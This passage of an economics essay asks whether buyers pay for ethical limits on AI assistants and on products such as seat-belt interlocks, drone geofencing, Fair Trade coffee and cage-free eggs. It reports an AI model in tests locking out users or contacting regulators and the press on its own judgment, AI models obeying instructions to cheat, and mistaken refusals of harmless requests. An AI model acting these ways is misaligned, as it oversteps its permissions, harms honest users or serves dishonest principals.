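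In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. When the instructions were to cheat on every roll, about half of the human agents refused, even though they had a financial incentive to comply. The AI models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly obeyed.

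The most effective remedy was a strongly worded ban on cheating at this particular task, added to the user's message. A maker would struggle to write such a ban for every task, and a user who wants to cheat won't add one.

An obedient assistant therefore has an advantage over human staff for a dishonest employer, because some staff would refuse to cheat. If its maker made it refuse too, the employer might stop buying it. But people asked for honesty in about three quarters of the instructions, and those who want honest work lose nothing when an assistant refuses to lie, as long as it doesn't mistake their requests for dishonest ones. None of the three studies offered people a choice between an assistant that would cheat for them and one that wouldn't, so they don't show how many of those who didn't ask for honesty would have switched to another assistant if theirs had refused.

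### An assistant that reports its user

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, wrote on X about the model's behavior in tests. If it concluded that a user was doing something seriously wrong, and it had the necessary access to the user's computer, it might contact regulators or the press, or lock the user out. Bowman later explained that this happened only in controlled tests in which the model had unusually broad permissions.

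VentureBeat reported a major backlash against the behaviour among developers and heavy users of AI. It first called the behaviour a feature, then corrected this because Anthropic had not deliberately designed it. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called the behaviour a "massive betrayal of trust", according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 Outperforms GPT-4.1 but Raises Ethical Alarms*.

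Angry posts from people in the industry don't show how many customers left, and some of the critics had a commercial interest in embarrassing Anthropic. But the objection is easy to understand, because a user can ignore a refusal or go elsewhere without anyone else knowing, whereas they can't undo an assistant's report to the police.

Honest customers have reason to worry too, because the assistant may be wrong. Suppose an honest accountancy firm uses one to check its clients' books, and once in every 100,000 jobs the assistant reports an innocent client for fraud. If each false report costs the firm $200,000 in compensation and lost business, false reports cost it an average of $2 a job. If the assistant saves only $1.50 of an accountant's time on each job, the firm should stop using it.

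An assistant could instead tell the accountant what it had found and leave the decision to her. The firm might well pay extra for that, since it wants to catch clients who cheat. But if the firm's own books are crooked, warning the boss protects nobody, and only an outside report would help the victims. Buyers are least likely to pay for this kind of ethical constraint, though the case for protecting third parties can be very strong.

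### Demand for fewer limits

If enough people dislike refusals, a company can attract them by refusing less. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how much users value answer quality and how they respond to the chance of a refusal. They then calculated how each model's market share would change under different rules.

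Models that companies keep private gave better answers and had a larger share of the market than open models, which anyone can download and run, but they also refused more often. Refusing less let open models compete for risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that if every model had to follow the same rules, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the companies that keep their models private.

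The result suggests a real but limited demand for assistants with fewer restrictions. Most users want good answers to ordinary requests, so the stricter companies still have more of the market. The users who want fewer restrictions are valuable mainly to companies that can't compete on quality. xAI seems to have had a similar group in mind when it launched the "spicy mode" of Grok's image generator.

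The same finding complicates the case for a legal requirement, because a uniform rule would stop companies from competing by dropping their limits but would also take away one of the few advantages that smaller rivals have. A large company that asks for such a rule may be sincere about ethics and still expect to profit from it.

Neither votes nor download counts can show how many people use the open models for tasks that other models refuse. One person may download a model ten times to test it, and a business may download it once and serve a million customers. People also choose open models because they are cheap, or because they don't want to send private documents to another company.

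### The move to Claude in 2026

At the end of February 2026, consumers had an unusual chance to reward a company for keeping an ethical constraint. Anthropic had refused to drop certain limits on what the US military could do with Claude, and on 27 February OpenAI announced a deal to replace it. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the contract at up to $200 million.

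The next day, US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days, according to Sensor Tower (2026), a company that tracks app use. From 28 February to 3 March, daily deletions were on average 200% higher than in those 30 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude became the most popular iPhone app on the Saturday and led on all phones in the country by the Monday. The number of one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775%.

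These are revealed preferences. They are better evidence than most product comparisons because people's knowledge of the two companies changed over a weekend, while neither assistant became much smarter or cheaper.

However, the percentages are less impressive than they look, because we don't know from them how many people normally delete the app. If 1 user in 5,000 deleted it on an ordinary day, a rise of 295% would mean that about 1 in 1,270 did so on that Saturday, and nearly everybody would have kept it. Some of the people who downloaded Claude may have been curious about an app in the news and kept using ChatGPT too.

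Sensor Tower's figures also stop on 3 March, three days after the surge began. A boycott costs a company little if the boycotters return a month later. At $20 a month, for example, Anthropic would have needed about 830,000 new subscribers who stayed for a full year to bring in $200 million from consumers, and a chart of free downloads can't show whether it got them.

The users who switched were also not choosing an assistant that would restrain them. Anthropic's limits applied to the military, and Claude was no more likely to refuse these users' requests than it had been the week before. They were in the same position as the shoppers who liked an AI that stopped a shoe company from cutting corners. Some may also have been protesting against the government rather than supporting any particular limit. Their behaviour is good evidence that some consumers care how a company treats third parties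 and will go to a little trouble over it, but it is very little evidence of whether they would accept a limit on themselves.

### What business customers pay for

Anthropic's revenue also grew in 2026, but revenue reflects the value of everything a product does, so the growth doesn't prove that customers paid for ethics. A software company, for example, may be paying for Claude because it writes good code, and may be willing to pay just as much if Anthropic had no moral limits.

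Many businesses also want an assistant to be predictable. A bank that uses an assistant to answer customers' questions doesn't want it to insult anybody, invent an interest rate or act outside its instructions. Training an assistant to refuse bad requests may also make it more reliable in these ways, so the bank might pay for that reliability even if it doesn't care about ethics.

However, employers have a good reason to pay for one moral limit, a refusal to help with fraud. The business buys the assistant but its employees use it, so the person refused is usually an employee, not the buyer. Suppose a bank has 10,000 employees, and each year an obedient assistant would help one of them steal $500,000 from it. An assistant that refused would be worth $50 more per employee per year to the bank.

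The same bank has no financial reason to pay for an assistant that refuses to help it overcharge its customers, unless it expects to be caught. So even if researchers showed that businesses pay more for assistants with moral limits, they would still need to ask whom those limits protect. They could usefully test this by offering businesses two versions of the same model, equally good at coding, only one of which refuses to help the business deceive outsiders.

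### When a limit helps its owner make a deal

A selfish buyer might have another reason to want an assistant that can't cheat. If other people can see that it can't, they may be more willing to deal with him. Ao and Wu explore this with a model in which strangers trade through AI assistants. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who prefer to deal honestly but only with someone who will do the same. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

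Suppose two honest traders gain £3 each and two cheats gain £1 each. If only one cheats, he gains £5 and his victim gets nothing. A conditional cooperator also values an honest deal for its own sake, at an extra £3, so he would rather be honest with an honest partner (worth £6 to him) than cheat him (worth £5). But he won't risk honesty unless he thinks at least half of strangers will be honest too. If only 40% of people are conditional cooperators, he can't expect that many to be honest, so everyone cheats and makes £1.

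In the next case, people trade through either a moral assistant, which can only deal honestly, or an unconstrained one, and everyone can see which kind the other person has. A cooperator who meets a moral assistant knows that it can't cheat him, so he deals honestly too. With these numbers, 70% of the cooperators would use the moral assistant. They would make £1.20 on average, up from £1, and would also have the satisfaction of dealing honestly.

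Selfish people do even better, making £2.12 on average, because they keep the unconstrained assistant and cheat everyone whose assistant can't cheat back. Ao and Wu assume that types of people who make more money become more common over time. Because the moral assistant makes honest people easy to exploit, the share of cooperators falls, and in this example nobody uses the moral assistant once that share reaches one in six.

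This depends heavily on the assumption that dishonesty spreads when it is profitable. People also learn their morals from parents and friends, and traders who cheat usually get a bad reputation, whereas the strangers in the model never meet again. Ao and Wu also show that results can improve if people may refuse to trade. In one possible outcome, everyone refuses to trade with the owner of an unconstrained assistant, so even selfish people choose the moral one.

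For that to work, traders must be able to see each other's limits. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent Protocol, a technical standard under which an assistant presents a card describing its provider and abilities. The card doesn't yet certify what the assistant will refuse to do, so a cheat could still claim to have a moral assistant.

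## Products that restrained their own users

Some cars and drones were overruling their owners long before assistants began refusing requests. Each of these products enforces one fixed rule, so they are ethical robots only in a limited sense. But people have bought them and lived with them for years, which nobody has yet done with a more ambitious ethical robot.

A plausible hypothesis is that buyers tolerate a constraint if it protects them rather than other people and seldom interrupts them, and otherwise reject it. This fits the best-known case, a car that wouldn't start, but is harder to reconcile with several others.

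### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s American cars had seat belts, but only 11% to 14% of people wore them, according to Marist Poll. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety rules for cars, tried a warning light and a buzzer that lasted at least a minute. Drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting it so that it stayed pulled out, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004).

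From August 1973, NHTSA required a seat belt interlock on new cars that had no automatic crash protection. The engine would start only if the people in the front seats sat down and then fastened their belts, so they could no longer get around the system by leaving the belts permanently buckled.

The interlock greatly increased seat belt use at first. Observers at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers in 1974 models wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only the buzzer. A government survey of 19 cities found rates of 67% and 28%.

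But for someone who made four trips a day and normally wore a belt on one in eight of them, the car would have failed to start three or four times a day. Members of Congress received so many angry letters that the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported. Later in 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The short reminder that replaced them had almost no effect on belt use. In a test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder buckled up, compared with 12.8% of those without it.

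Many owners had disconnected the interlock themselves before Congress acted. In a later survey reported by Automotive Fleet, belt use in 1974 models had fallen to 29.2%, only eight percentage points higher than in 1976 models.

The seat-belt interlock mainly protected the person it annoyed, so having to sacrifice themselves for strangers can't be why drivers rebelled. Many didn't believe they needed protecting. In a 1978 survey, many people who didn't wear belts thought belts were themselves a serious danger.

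NHTSA had some warning, because before the rule it paid for a study of rental cars in which a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. Belt use in the study was 56% with the interlock and about 50% with a buzzer, so the buzzer looked nearly as good. But the buzzer barely worked in privately owned cars, partly because owners were more willing than renters to tamper with it. Researchers who test how people react to a robot they don't own could similarly misjudge how owners would behave.

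Americans later accepted laws that required them to wear seat belts. Belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 62% in 1992 as states passed them. Police stop unbelted drivers only occasionally, whereas the interlock kept the car from starting whenever the driver was unbelted.

Carmakers also returned to the idea in a gentler form. The Transportation Research Board describes a seat belt reminder that Ford introduced voluntarily in some of its 2000 models. If the driver was still unbelted after about a minute, the reminder chimed for six seconds, paused for thirty, and repeated this for up to five minutes. By then most Americans wore belts, so most of Ford's customers would rarely have heard it.

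When a machine intervenes also seems to matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, later asked people about an interlock that lets the engine start but keeps the car out of gear. About 80% found it acceptable, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, but only 32% favoured one that stopped the engine from starting. The original interlock wouldn't let drivers warm up the engine without a belt.

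### Airbags

An airbag restrains people only in a crash, but it is a useful comparison because it protects the buyer without ever interrupting them. If the hypothesis were complete, airbags would have sold easily from the start.

Few buyers chose airbags when General Motors offered them on some Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs in the mid-1970s. The company expected to sell 100,000 cars with airbags but built only about 10,000, according to Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt*. *Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977) counted about 11,000 on the road, including Chevrolets that the company had put into fleets as a trial.

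*A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (Booz, Allen and Hamilton, 1983) drew on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. It concluded that sellers would first have to overcome fears and doubts that let people dismiss airbags as not worth the money. Critics accused General Motors of discouraging interest in airbags.

Price was another obstacle. In 1974 Time put the cost at perhaps $200 a car if every car had airbags. Lee Iacocca, then president of Ford, thought they might sell for $335 as an option. Low sales therefore kept the price high, which in turn discouraged sales.

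A 1984 regulation changed this. It required every new car to have either a driver's airbag or seat belts that closed automatically by the 1990 model year. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, report that airbags were rare until the rule took full effect. In 1988 Chrysler, which Iacocca was by then running, announced that it would put airbags in all its cars by 1990. It said regulation was the main reason, but it also advertised the airbags heavily. Ford and General Motors moved more slowly and said customers wouldn't pay for them.

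The share of consumers who said they would pay an extra $500 for an airbag rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992. Congress passed a law in 1991 that required airbags in all new cars by the 1997 model year, but many manufacturers installed them ahead of its deadlines.

Economists disagree about how much credit the law deserves. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, argue that manufacturers offered airbags because consumers would pay for them, and that consumers became more willing to pay as they heard from friends and the media about crashes in which airbags had worked. Rohlfs and colleagues provide some support for this, estimating that in 1991 used cars with a driver's airbag sold for $2,000 to $8,000 more than they would have without one, in 2010 dollars.

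But the law already required manufacturers to install some kind of automatic protection, which ruled out the cheapest option of doing nothing. Customers strongly preferred airbags to automatic belts, which were awkward and unreliable, and that preference decided which device manufacturers chose.

Airbags also offered buyers far more protection than a car's crash setting would. A driver's airbag prevented about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles, or about one for every 5,000 vehicles over ten years. That is 200 times the one-in-a-million risk Ann could avoid by buying a self-protective car.

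Even so, the premium for airbags fell every year and became negative in the early 2000s. In 1996 and 1997, the press reported that airbags could endanger young children and short drivers, and Rohlfs and colleagues think a sizable minority of buyers distrusted airbags enough to prefer a car without one.

### Speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance reads road signs or map data and reacts when the driver goes over the limit. It has been mandatory on every new car sold in the European Union since 7 July 2024, according to RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*. It protects the driver as well as people outside the car. Claims Journal (2024) reports that speeding is a factor in more than a quarter of American road deaths, or over 12,000 in 2022.

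*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose between a system that warns drivers and one that tries to hold the speed down. Drivers can switch either off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. The regulation also forbids the system to keep records of when they broke the limit, beyond what it needs to work, so it can't be used to report them.

British buyers get much the same system, although British law doesn't require it. The RAC expected manufacturers to leave it in because removing it from cars sold in Britain would add to production costs. Manufacturers therefore don't need to ask whether British buyers want the constraint.

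Estimates of how many drivers switch off speed assistance vary. In January 2025 the consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 British car owners and found that 46% of those with the system switched it off at least some of the time. Two months later, *Choosing a new vehicle*, a survey of 2,016 drivers for the road safety charity Brake, found that 10.9% had switched it off. But only about a third of the drivers surveyed said their car had the system, so the share among those who could switch it off was probably between a quarter and a third.

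The European regulation should produce better evidence because it requires data on what drivers do, rather than what they remember doing. Manufacturers must tell the authorities how much of the time or distance people drive with the system on, and the Commission was due to receive the combined figures at least every six months from July 2024 to July 2026.

Some people who switch off speed assistance object to how it works rather than to speed limits. One Which? respondent's Hyundai gave the limit as 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. Jonathan Hewett, the head of the British research centre Thatcham Research, says in Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink* that a system which misreads limits and intervenes unexpectedly doesn't help drivers. He wants regulators to demand accuracy on real roads. Of the drivers in Brake's survey who had switched speed assistance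 off, 43.5% found it annoying and 31.3% didn't think it would make them safer.

More of Brake's respondents nevertheless wanted it made compulsory (66.9%) than wanted it in their own next car (52.1%). They may have wanted other people to slow down, as a social dilemma would predict. But they answered yes or no on each feature for the first question and picked from a list for the second, which may explain some of the gap. Most (56.4%) also thought drivers should be able to choose which safety features to use.

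### Who is in the driving seat

Some businesses pay for a stricter version of speed assistance that stops the driver from accelerating past the local limit. According to IIHS's *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* (2026), most such systems can be set to allow a margin above the limit. Many fleets had already used simpler devices that cap a vehicle's speed at, say, 65 mph everywhere.

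Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, studied 13 fleets that had chosen to try the technology. The managers' main reasons were the safety of drivers and other road users, and money, since speeding leads to fines and can raise insurance costs. The study shows that some employers will pay for a machine that constantly restrains their staff, but it doesn't show how many other companies would want one.

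Drivers may feel differently. In a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, 59% did not keep their assistance systems on all the time, and nearly one in five often switched them off, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). An employer who wants the constraint to work therefore has to buy one that drivers can't switch off.

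### Drones that refused to take off

DJI, a Chinese company and the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced no-fly zones in 2013, although no law required it to. Its drones compared their position with a map and would not take off in or fly into restricted areas, such as those around airports and prisons. This mostly protected third parties, including airline passengers.

DJI may have hoped to avoid legislation. In 2015 Senator Chuck Schumer proposed making such geofencing compulsory in every drone sold in America, but the bill stalled. An expert quoted by Fortune (2015) thought the industry was responding to regulators' worries, perhaps to hold off harsher laws. Fortune also reported that DJI let users with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves.

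On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings, as it had begun to do in Europe a year earlier. In its announcement, DJI (2025) argued that the pilot is legally responsible for the flight and should have control. It also pointed out that its map had not always matched the official one.

Its most persuasive reason was that the constraint stopped people who had permission to fly. A pilot could get instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. This was worst for rescue services. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, guidance for agencies in Colorado, includes a sample letter for them to send to DJI on headed paper.

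DJI says the change has not increased risk in Europe, though it has an interest in saying so. It also argues that enforcement is easier now that drones must broadcast an identifying signal, like a licence plate. In *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* (Commercial UAV News), a specialist disagrees because the technology has limits and many owners of older drones probably don't comply.

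The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) mentions that an unauthorised DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft at about the time DJI replaced the zones with warnings. One collision can't show whether the warnings are less safe, but it does show that a careless pilot can endanger other people.

Neither buyers nor legislators clearly decided the outcome. Customers bought DJI's geofenced drones for more than eleven years, and the company did not claim that it had been losing sales. Regulators could have required geofencing but chose to rely on identification and training. That left DJI with a constraint that annoyed its professional customers and that no authority had asked it to keep.

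### Guns that recognise their owner

Some guns fire only for an authorised user, whom they identify by a fingerprint, a face or a paired device such as a watch. The lock protects a child who finds the gun, an owner whose attacker grabs it, and anyone a thief might shoot. If it works, it never hinders the owner.

Many American gun owners opposed smart guns, partly because of a law meant to promote them. The law, passed in New Jersey in 2002, required the state's dealers to sell only smart handguns starting a few years after such guns went on sale anywhere in the country. Even people who wanted a smart gun therefore had a reason to oppose its sale, since it would limit what everyone else in New Jersey could buy. In 2014 a Maryland dealer planned to sell a German model, the Armatix iP1, but gave up after protests that included death threats. In 2019 New Jersey replaced the law with a requirement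 that dealers stock at least one approved model.

A buyer may also fear that the lock will fail when he needs the gun. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he will die as a result. If, like Ann, he would pay £5 to avoid a one in a million risk of death, the lock's other benefits have to be worth more than £500 to him. By comparison, a driver who minded each of the interlock's refusals as much as losing 5p would have paid about £64 a year to be rid of it.

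### Testing the hypothesis

| Product | Who benefits | How often it interrupts ordinary use | Can the user override it? | Did the law require it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Mainly the person restrained | Several times a day for someone who doesn't wear a belt | Only by tampering | Yes, on 1974 models | Drivers disconnected it and Congress ended the requirement |
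| Airbags | People in the car | Never | Not relevant | Yes, in stages | Failed in the 1970s, became popular around 1990, then universal |
| EU speed assistance | Driver and other road users | Often for someone who speeds, or if it misreads signs | Yes, until the next start | Yes | Many drivers switch it off, but most seem to leave it on |
| Strict speed limiting in fleets | Other road users, driver and employer | Whenever the driver tries to speed | Only within the employer's margin | No | Some employers pay for it |
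| DJI geofencing | Mostly third parties | Rarely for most hobbyists, often for some professionals | In some zones, or with DJI's approval | No | Lasted over eleven years, then became a warning |
| Authorised-user guns | Household, owner and third parties | Never, unless the lock fails | Usually not | New Jersey's 2002 law never took effect | Protests kept them out of shops |

Only the interlock fits the hypothesis neatly. The hypothesis predicts that airbags and authorised-user guns would both sell well, because they protect the buyer and rarely interrupt the user. Airbags sold well only after a regulation, an advertising campaign and years of evidence. Speed assistance and geofencing did better than the hypothesis predicts.

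The evidence supports the hypothesis's claim about interruptions better than its claim about who benefits. Lane-keeping assistance, which steers a drifting car back into its lane, mainly protects the people in the car, while speed assistance does more to protect those outside it. Yet 42% of the drivers in the Which? survey switched off lane keeping, almost as many as switched off speed assistance. The German truck drivers disabled lane keeping more than any other system.

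Drivers became much more tolerant of lane-keeping systems once manufacturers made them less irritating. IIHS researchers checked nearly 2,400 cars at dealerships around Washington and found the systems switched on in 87% of the cars that had them, up from 51% eight years earlier, according to Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts*. The systems protected the same people as before, so a change in who benefited can't explain the rise. Drivers also accept some machines that slow them down. In FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026), only 12.8% of drivers switched off adaptive cruise control, which brakes for the car in front but otherwise keeps to the driver's chosen speed.

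What people say they would buy still depends partly on who benefits. In Brake's survey, 65.8% said they would pay more for features that protect people inside the car, and 51.2% for features that protect people outside it. The gap is smaller than expected under the hypothesis, but the question didn't include a price, and the same doubt applies to surveys about ethically produced goods. Geofencing is the only product in the table that restrained buyers almost entirely for the sake of others, so these cases can't show how much buyers mind such restraints.

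How often a machine interrupts its owner depends partly on the owner. The interlock never stopped a driver who always fastened his belt before starting the car. A robot will stop an owner who doesn't want to poison any trees only when it makes a mistake, as happened to the pilots with FAA approval.

Suppose one robot owner in 100 gives a single malicious order each year, and the robot refuses it. Every owner also gives 2,000 harmless orders a year, and the robot wrongly refuses one in 1,000 of them. Every 100 robots would then make one justified refusal a year and 200 mistaken ones. The manufacturer would probably keep more customers by halving the mistakes than by making the robots obey malicious orders.

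## Whether people pay more for goods that spare others harm

If a robot never refused by mistake, its constraint would not inconvenience an owner who has no wish to poison his neighbour's trees. Whether he would pay extra for it would depend on how much he cares about his neighbour. Shops have sold similar goods for decades. Coffee grown without forced labour makes the same drink as any other, and an egg from an uncaged hen makes the same omelette, so a shopper who pays more for either is mostly paying to benefit the workers or the hens.

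### Fair Trade coffee in 26 stores

Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers in poor countries a minimum price and forbids forced and child labour. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira tested how much American shoppers value the label. They worked with a grocery chain in 26 of its New England stores in 2008 and 2009, and used the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees sold from bins, a French Roast and a cheaper blend.

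In the first experiment, half of the stores put a Fair Trade label on both bins, and the other half used a label of the same size and colour with only the brand name. After four weeks the stores swapped. Both coffees were Fair Trade certified throughout, so only the labels changed.

In the second experiment, all the stores used a Fair Trade label. For four weeks, each charged $1 a pound more and explained on the label that the extra money supported Fair Trade.

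| Coffee | Usual price per pound | Effect of the label on sales | Effect of charging $1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Roast | $11.99 | +8% | +2% |
| Blend | $10.99 | +13% | −30% |

The label raised combined sales of the two coffees by about 10%. Some of the increase probably came from customers switching from another coffee in the same store, since sales of an unlabelled darker French Roast fell by about 9%. The researchers also checked whether the plain label had put people off, and found that sales hardly changed from the weeks before in stores that started with it.

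The 2% rise in French Roast sales after the price increase could easily be chance, since the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 18%. But when the coffee had no label linking its price to Fair Trade, its sales were about as sensitive to price as those of the other coffees, which suggests that an increase of this size would have cut them by roughly a third. That comparison relies on past discounts, and people may react differently to a price rise. Still, there was no sign that French Roast drinkers switched to the darker roast, which would have saved them a dollar.

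Buyers of the blend did not pay the premium. The extra dollar made the blend, previously one of the two cheapest coffees, average in price, and many of its buyers may have chosen it because it was cheap. Hainmueller and colleagues couldn't check this explanation because they had no data on individual customers.

This difference affects how much a seller can gain by raising prices. An average store sold about 17 pounds of French Roast and 9 pounds of the blend a week. Raising the usual price of French Roast alone by a dollar would have brought in about $22 more a week, while raising both prices by a dollar would have cut weekly revenue from the two coffees by about $2.

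These shoppers may have been unusually sympathetic. The chain was fairly expensive and known for supporting social causes, and 90% of the customers the researchers questioned knew what the label meant, compared with 23% of American consumers in a 2007 survey. But the experiments took place during a severe recession, when people had more reason than usual to save money.

Surveys suggest much stronger demand than sales do. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay a dollar. A few years later, Fair Trade had just over 3% of the retail coffee market. Some of those people may never have seen Fair Trade coffee in their usual shop, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

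### Voting against cages and buying caged eggs

In November 2018, 61% of Californian voters supported Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Yet only 14% of the eggs Californians ate were cage-free, according to *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025).

Voters and shoppers are not exactly the same people, since vegans vote but don't buy eggs. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) therefore had the same people shop and vote. Participants used real money and could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for everyone in their group. In the basic version of the experiment, about 80% of those who had chosen the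 cheaper cookie voted to ban it.

Vukina and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a purchase affects only a few hens, while a ban affects all of them. Suppose cage-free eggs cost $1 more per carton, and a shopper would pay one cent to spare the hens that laid each carton. She buys caged eggs because sparing those hens is worth less to her than the extra dollar. But if 1,000 other people each buy a carton of caged eggs too, a ban would spare the hens behind 1,001 cartons. That is worth $10.01 to her and costs her only $1, so she votes for it. Car buyers who want everyone to have a minimising car, but don't buy one, can reason the same way.

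This implies that the gap should grow with the number of people the vote affects. Paul and colleagues had participants vote in groups of roughly five or fifty, and found a larger gap in the small groups. Fifty is far fewer people than a California vote affects, but the result is still the opposite of what the theory predicts. Ignorance explained a little more of the gap, but even when the researchers made it very clear which eggs were in which cookie, the share who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of snacks bought with cage-free eggs. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk, one of the researchers, admits that they have no good answer.

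People may also vote for a ban without expecting to pay for it. After the vote, 22% to 43% of those who had previously bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the version of the experiment. Going without a cookie is easier than going without eggs, but a company that welcomed a law requiring ethical robots would also have to consider how many customers would choose not to buy a robot at all.

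The gap extends beyond food. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, asked more than 3,500 people about hypothetical cases in which they could donate to a cause, support government action, or do both. Most chose a combination. Nearly 20% would vote for a law but give no money themselves. According to AAEA's *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, most of this group seemed to want somebody else to pay, while others thought the government would do better than charities or found taxes more practical.

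### How much the law did for hens

By July 2026, about 48% of US hens laying table eggs were cage-free, up from 24% in 2021. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that 148.8 million hens were cage-free, including 21.9 million organic ones (USDA, 2026), out of a table-egg flock of 312 million (USDA, *Chickens and Eggs*, 2026).

State laws, rather than shoppers' choices, caused some of this growth. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* reports a government forecast that bans on selling non-compliant eggs would affect nearly 25% of Americans by 2026. If those people now eat only cage-free eggs, they account for about 25 of the 48 percentage points. The other 23 points would mean that about 31% of eggs in the rest of the country are cage-free. If people in the states with bans would have bought cage-free eggs at that rate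 anyway, the laws added about 17 points, or slightly over a third of the 48.

This is a rough estimate. The laws had a larger effect if farmers who rebuilt their barns for California also sold cage-free eggs elsewhere, and a smaller one if caterers in those states still use eggs from caged hens.

The remaining two thirds don't all reflect consumer choice, because many food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Humane League (2026), which campaigns for such promises, says companies have kept 92% of those that were due by 2024. Someone who orders pancakes at a restaurant that kept its promise gets cage-free eggs whether or not she cares about hens. Caputo, Lusk and colleagues (2023), in *The Transition to Cage-Free Eggs*, found that 56% of consumers did not know whether their grocery store had made such a promise.

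Companies can drop a promise more easily than they can ignore a law. In 2026 the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A said it might miss its own deadline for using only cage-free eggs, and blamed bird flu and other industry problems. It still follows state laws on cage-free eggs, according to Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*.

Caputo and colleagues, whose study the egg industry funded, also found that 55% of consumers chose eggs mainly by price and did not distinguish between caged and cage-free, while other groups would pay a significant premium. Farmers expected cage-free eggs to bring in 8% more revenue on average but to raise their costs by at least 8% to 19%, depending on the type of expense. Many therefore had little reason to switch unless a law or a large customer made them. A robot maker could be in the same position, and a hospital chain that insisted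 on robots with an ethical constraint might influence the maker more than thousands of sympathetic households would.

### Privacy, security and AI assistants

Home robots carry cameras, so buyers might also pay for limits on what happens to the pictures. How much people will pay for privacy depends heavily on whether they already have it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that linked their purchases to their names, then offered to swap it for the other. About half of those with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. Robot buyers might therefore value privacy much more if the privacy settings were on by default.

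Buyers can't easily judge whether an internet-connected camera is secure, and several governments have introduced or considered security labels for connected devices. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues tested some labels in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (2020). Participants repeatedly chose between imaginary products that differed in price and other features, without having to pay for any of them. The researchers used these choices to estimate how large a price rise would cancel the appeal of each feature. Participants were more likely to choose a device with a security label than one without, unless the label implied that security was weak. Their choices suggested that they would generally pay the most for better functions, but that with two of the labels they would pay as much for security.

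People buy secure cameras mainly to keep strangers from watching them, but they also protect other people by doing so, even if they don't care about them. In the Mirai attacks of 2016, criminals took over huge numbers of badly secured cameras and other devices and used them to knock websites offline. The owners often noticed nothing. Robot makers could similarly sell a constraint that protects third parties together with something the owner wants for himself.

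People seem less interested in features of an AI product that benefit only outsiders. *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022) reports a choice experiment about personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 people in Germany. Participants valued an assistant that could explain itself, which helps the user, though a small extra cost was enough to cancel out that preference. They hardly cared how much energy the assistant used, and most of the harm from wasted energy falls on other people.

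The Germans' indifference doesn't mean that they would be equally indifferent to harming a neighbour. An assistant's contribution to global warming is tiny and hard to picture, whereas the owner of the pear tree lives next door to the buyer and may stop speaking to him. That might not deter him, however, if he wants to annoy her.

### What a label does

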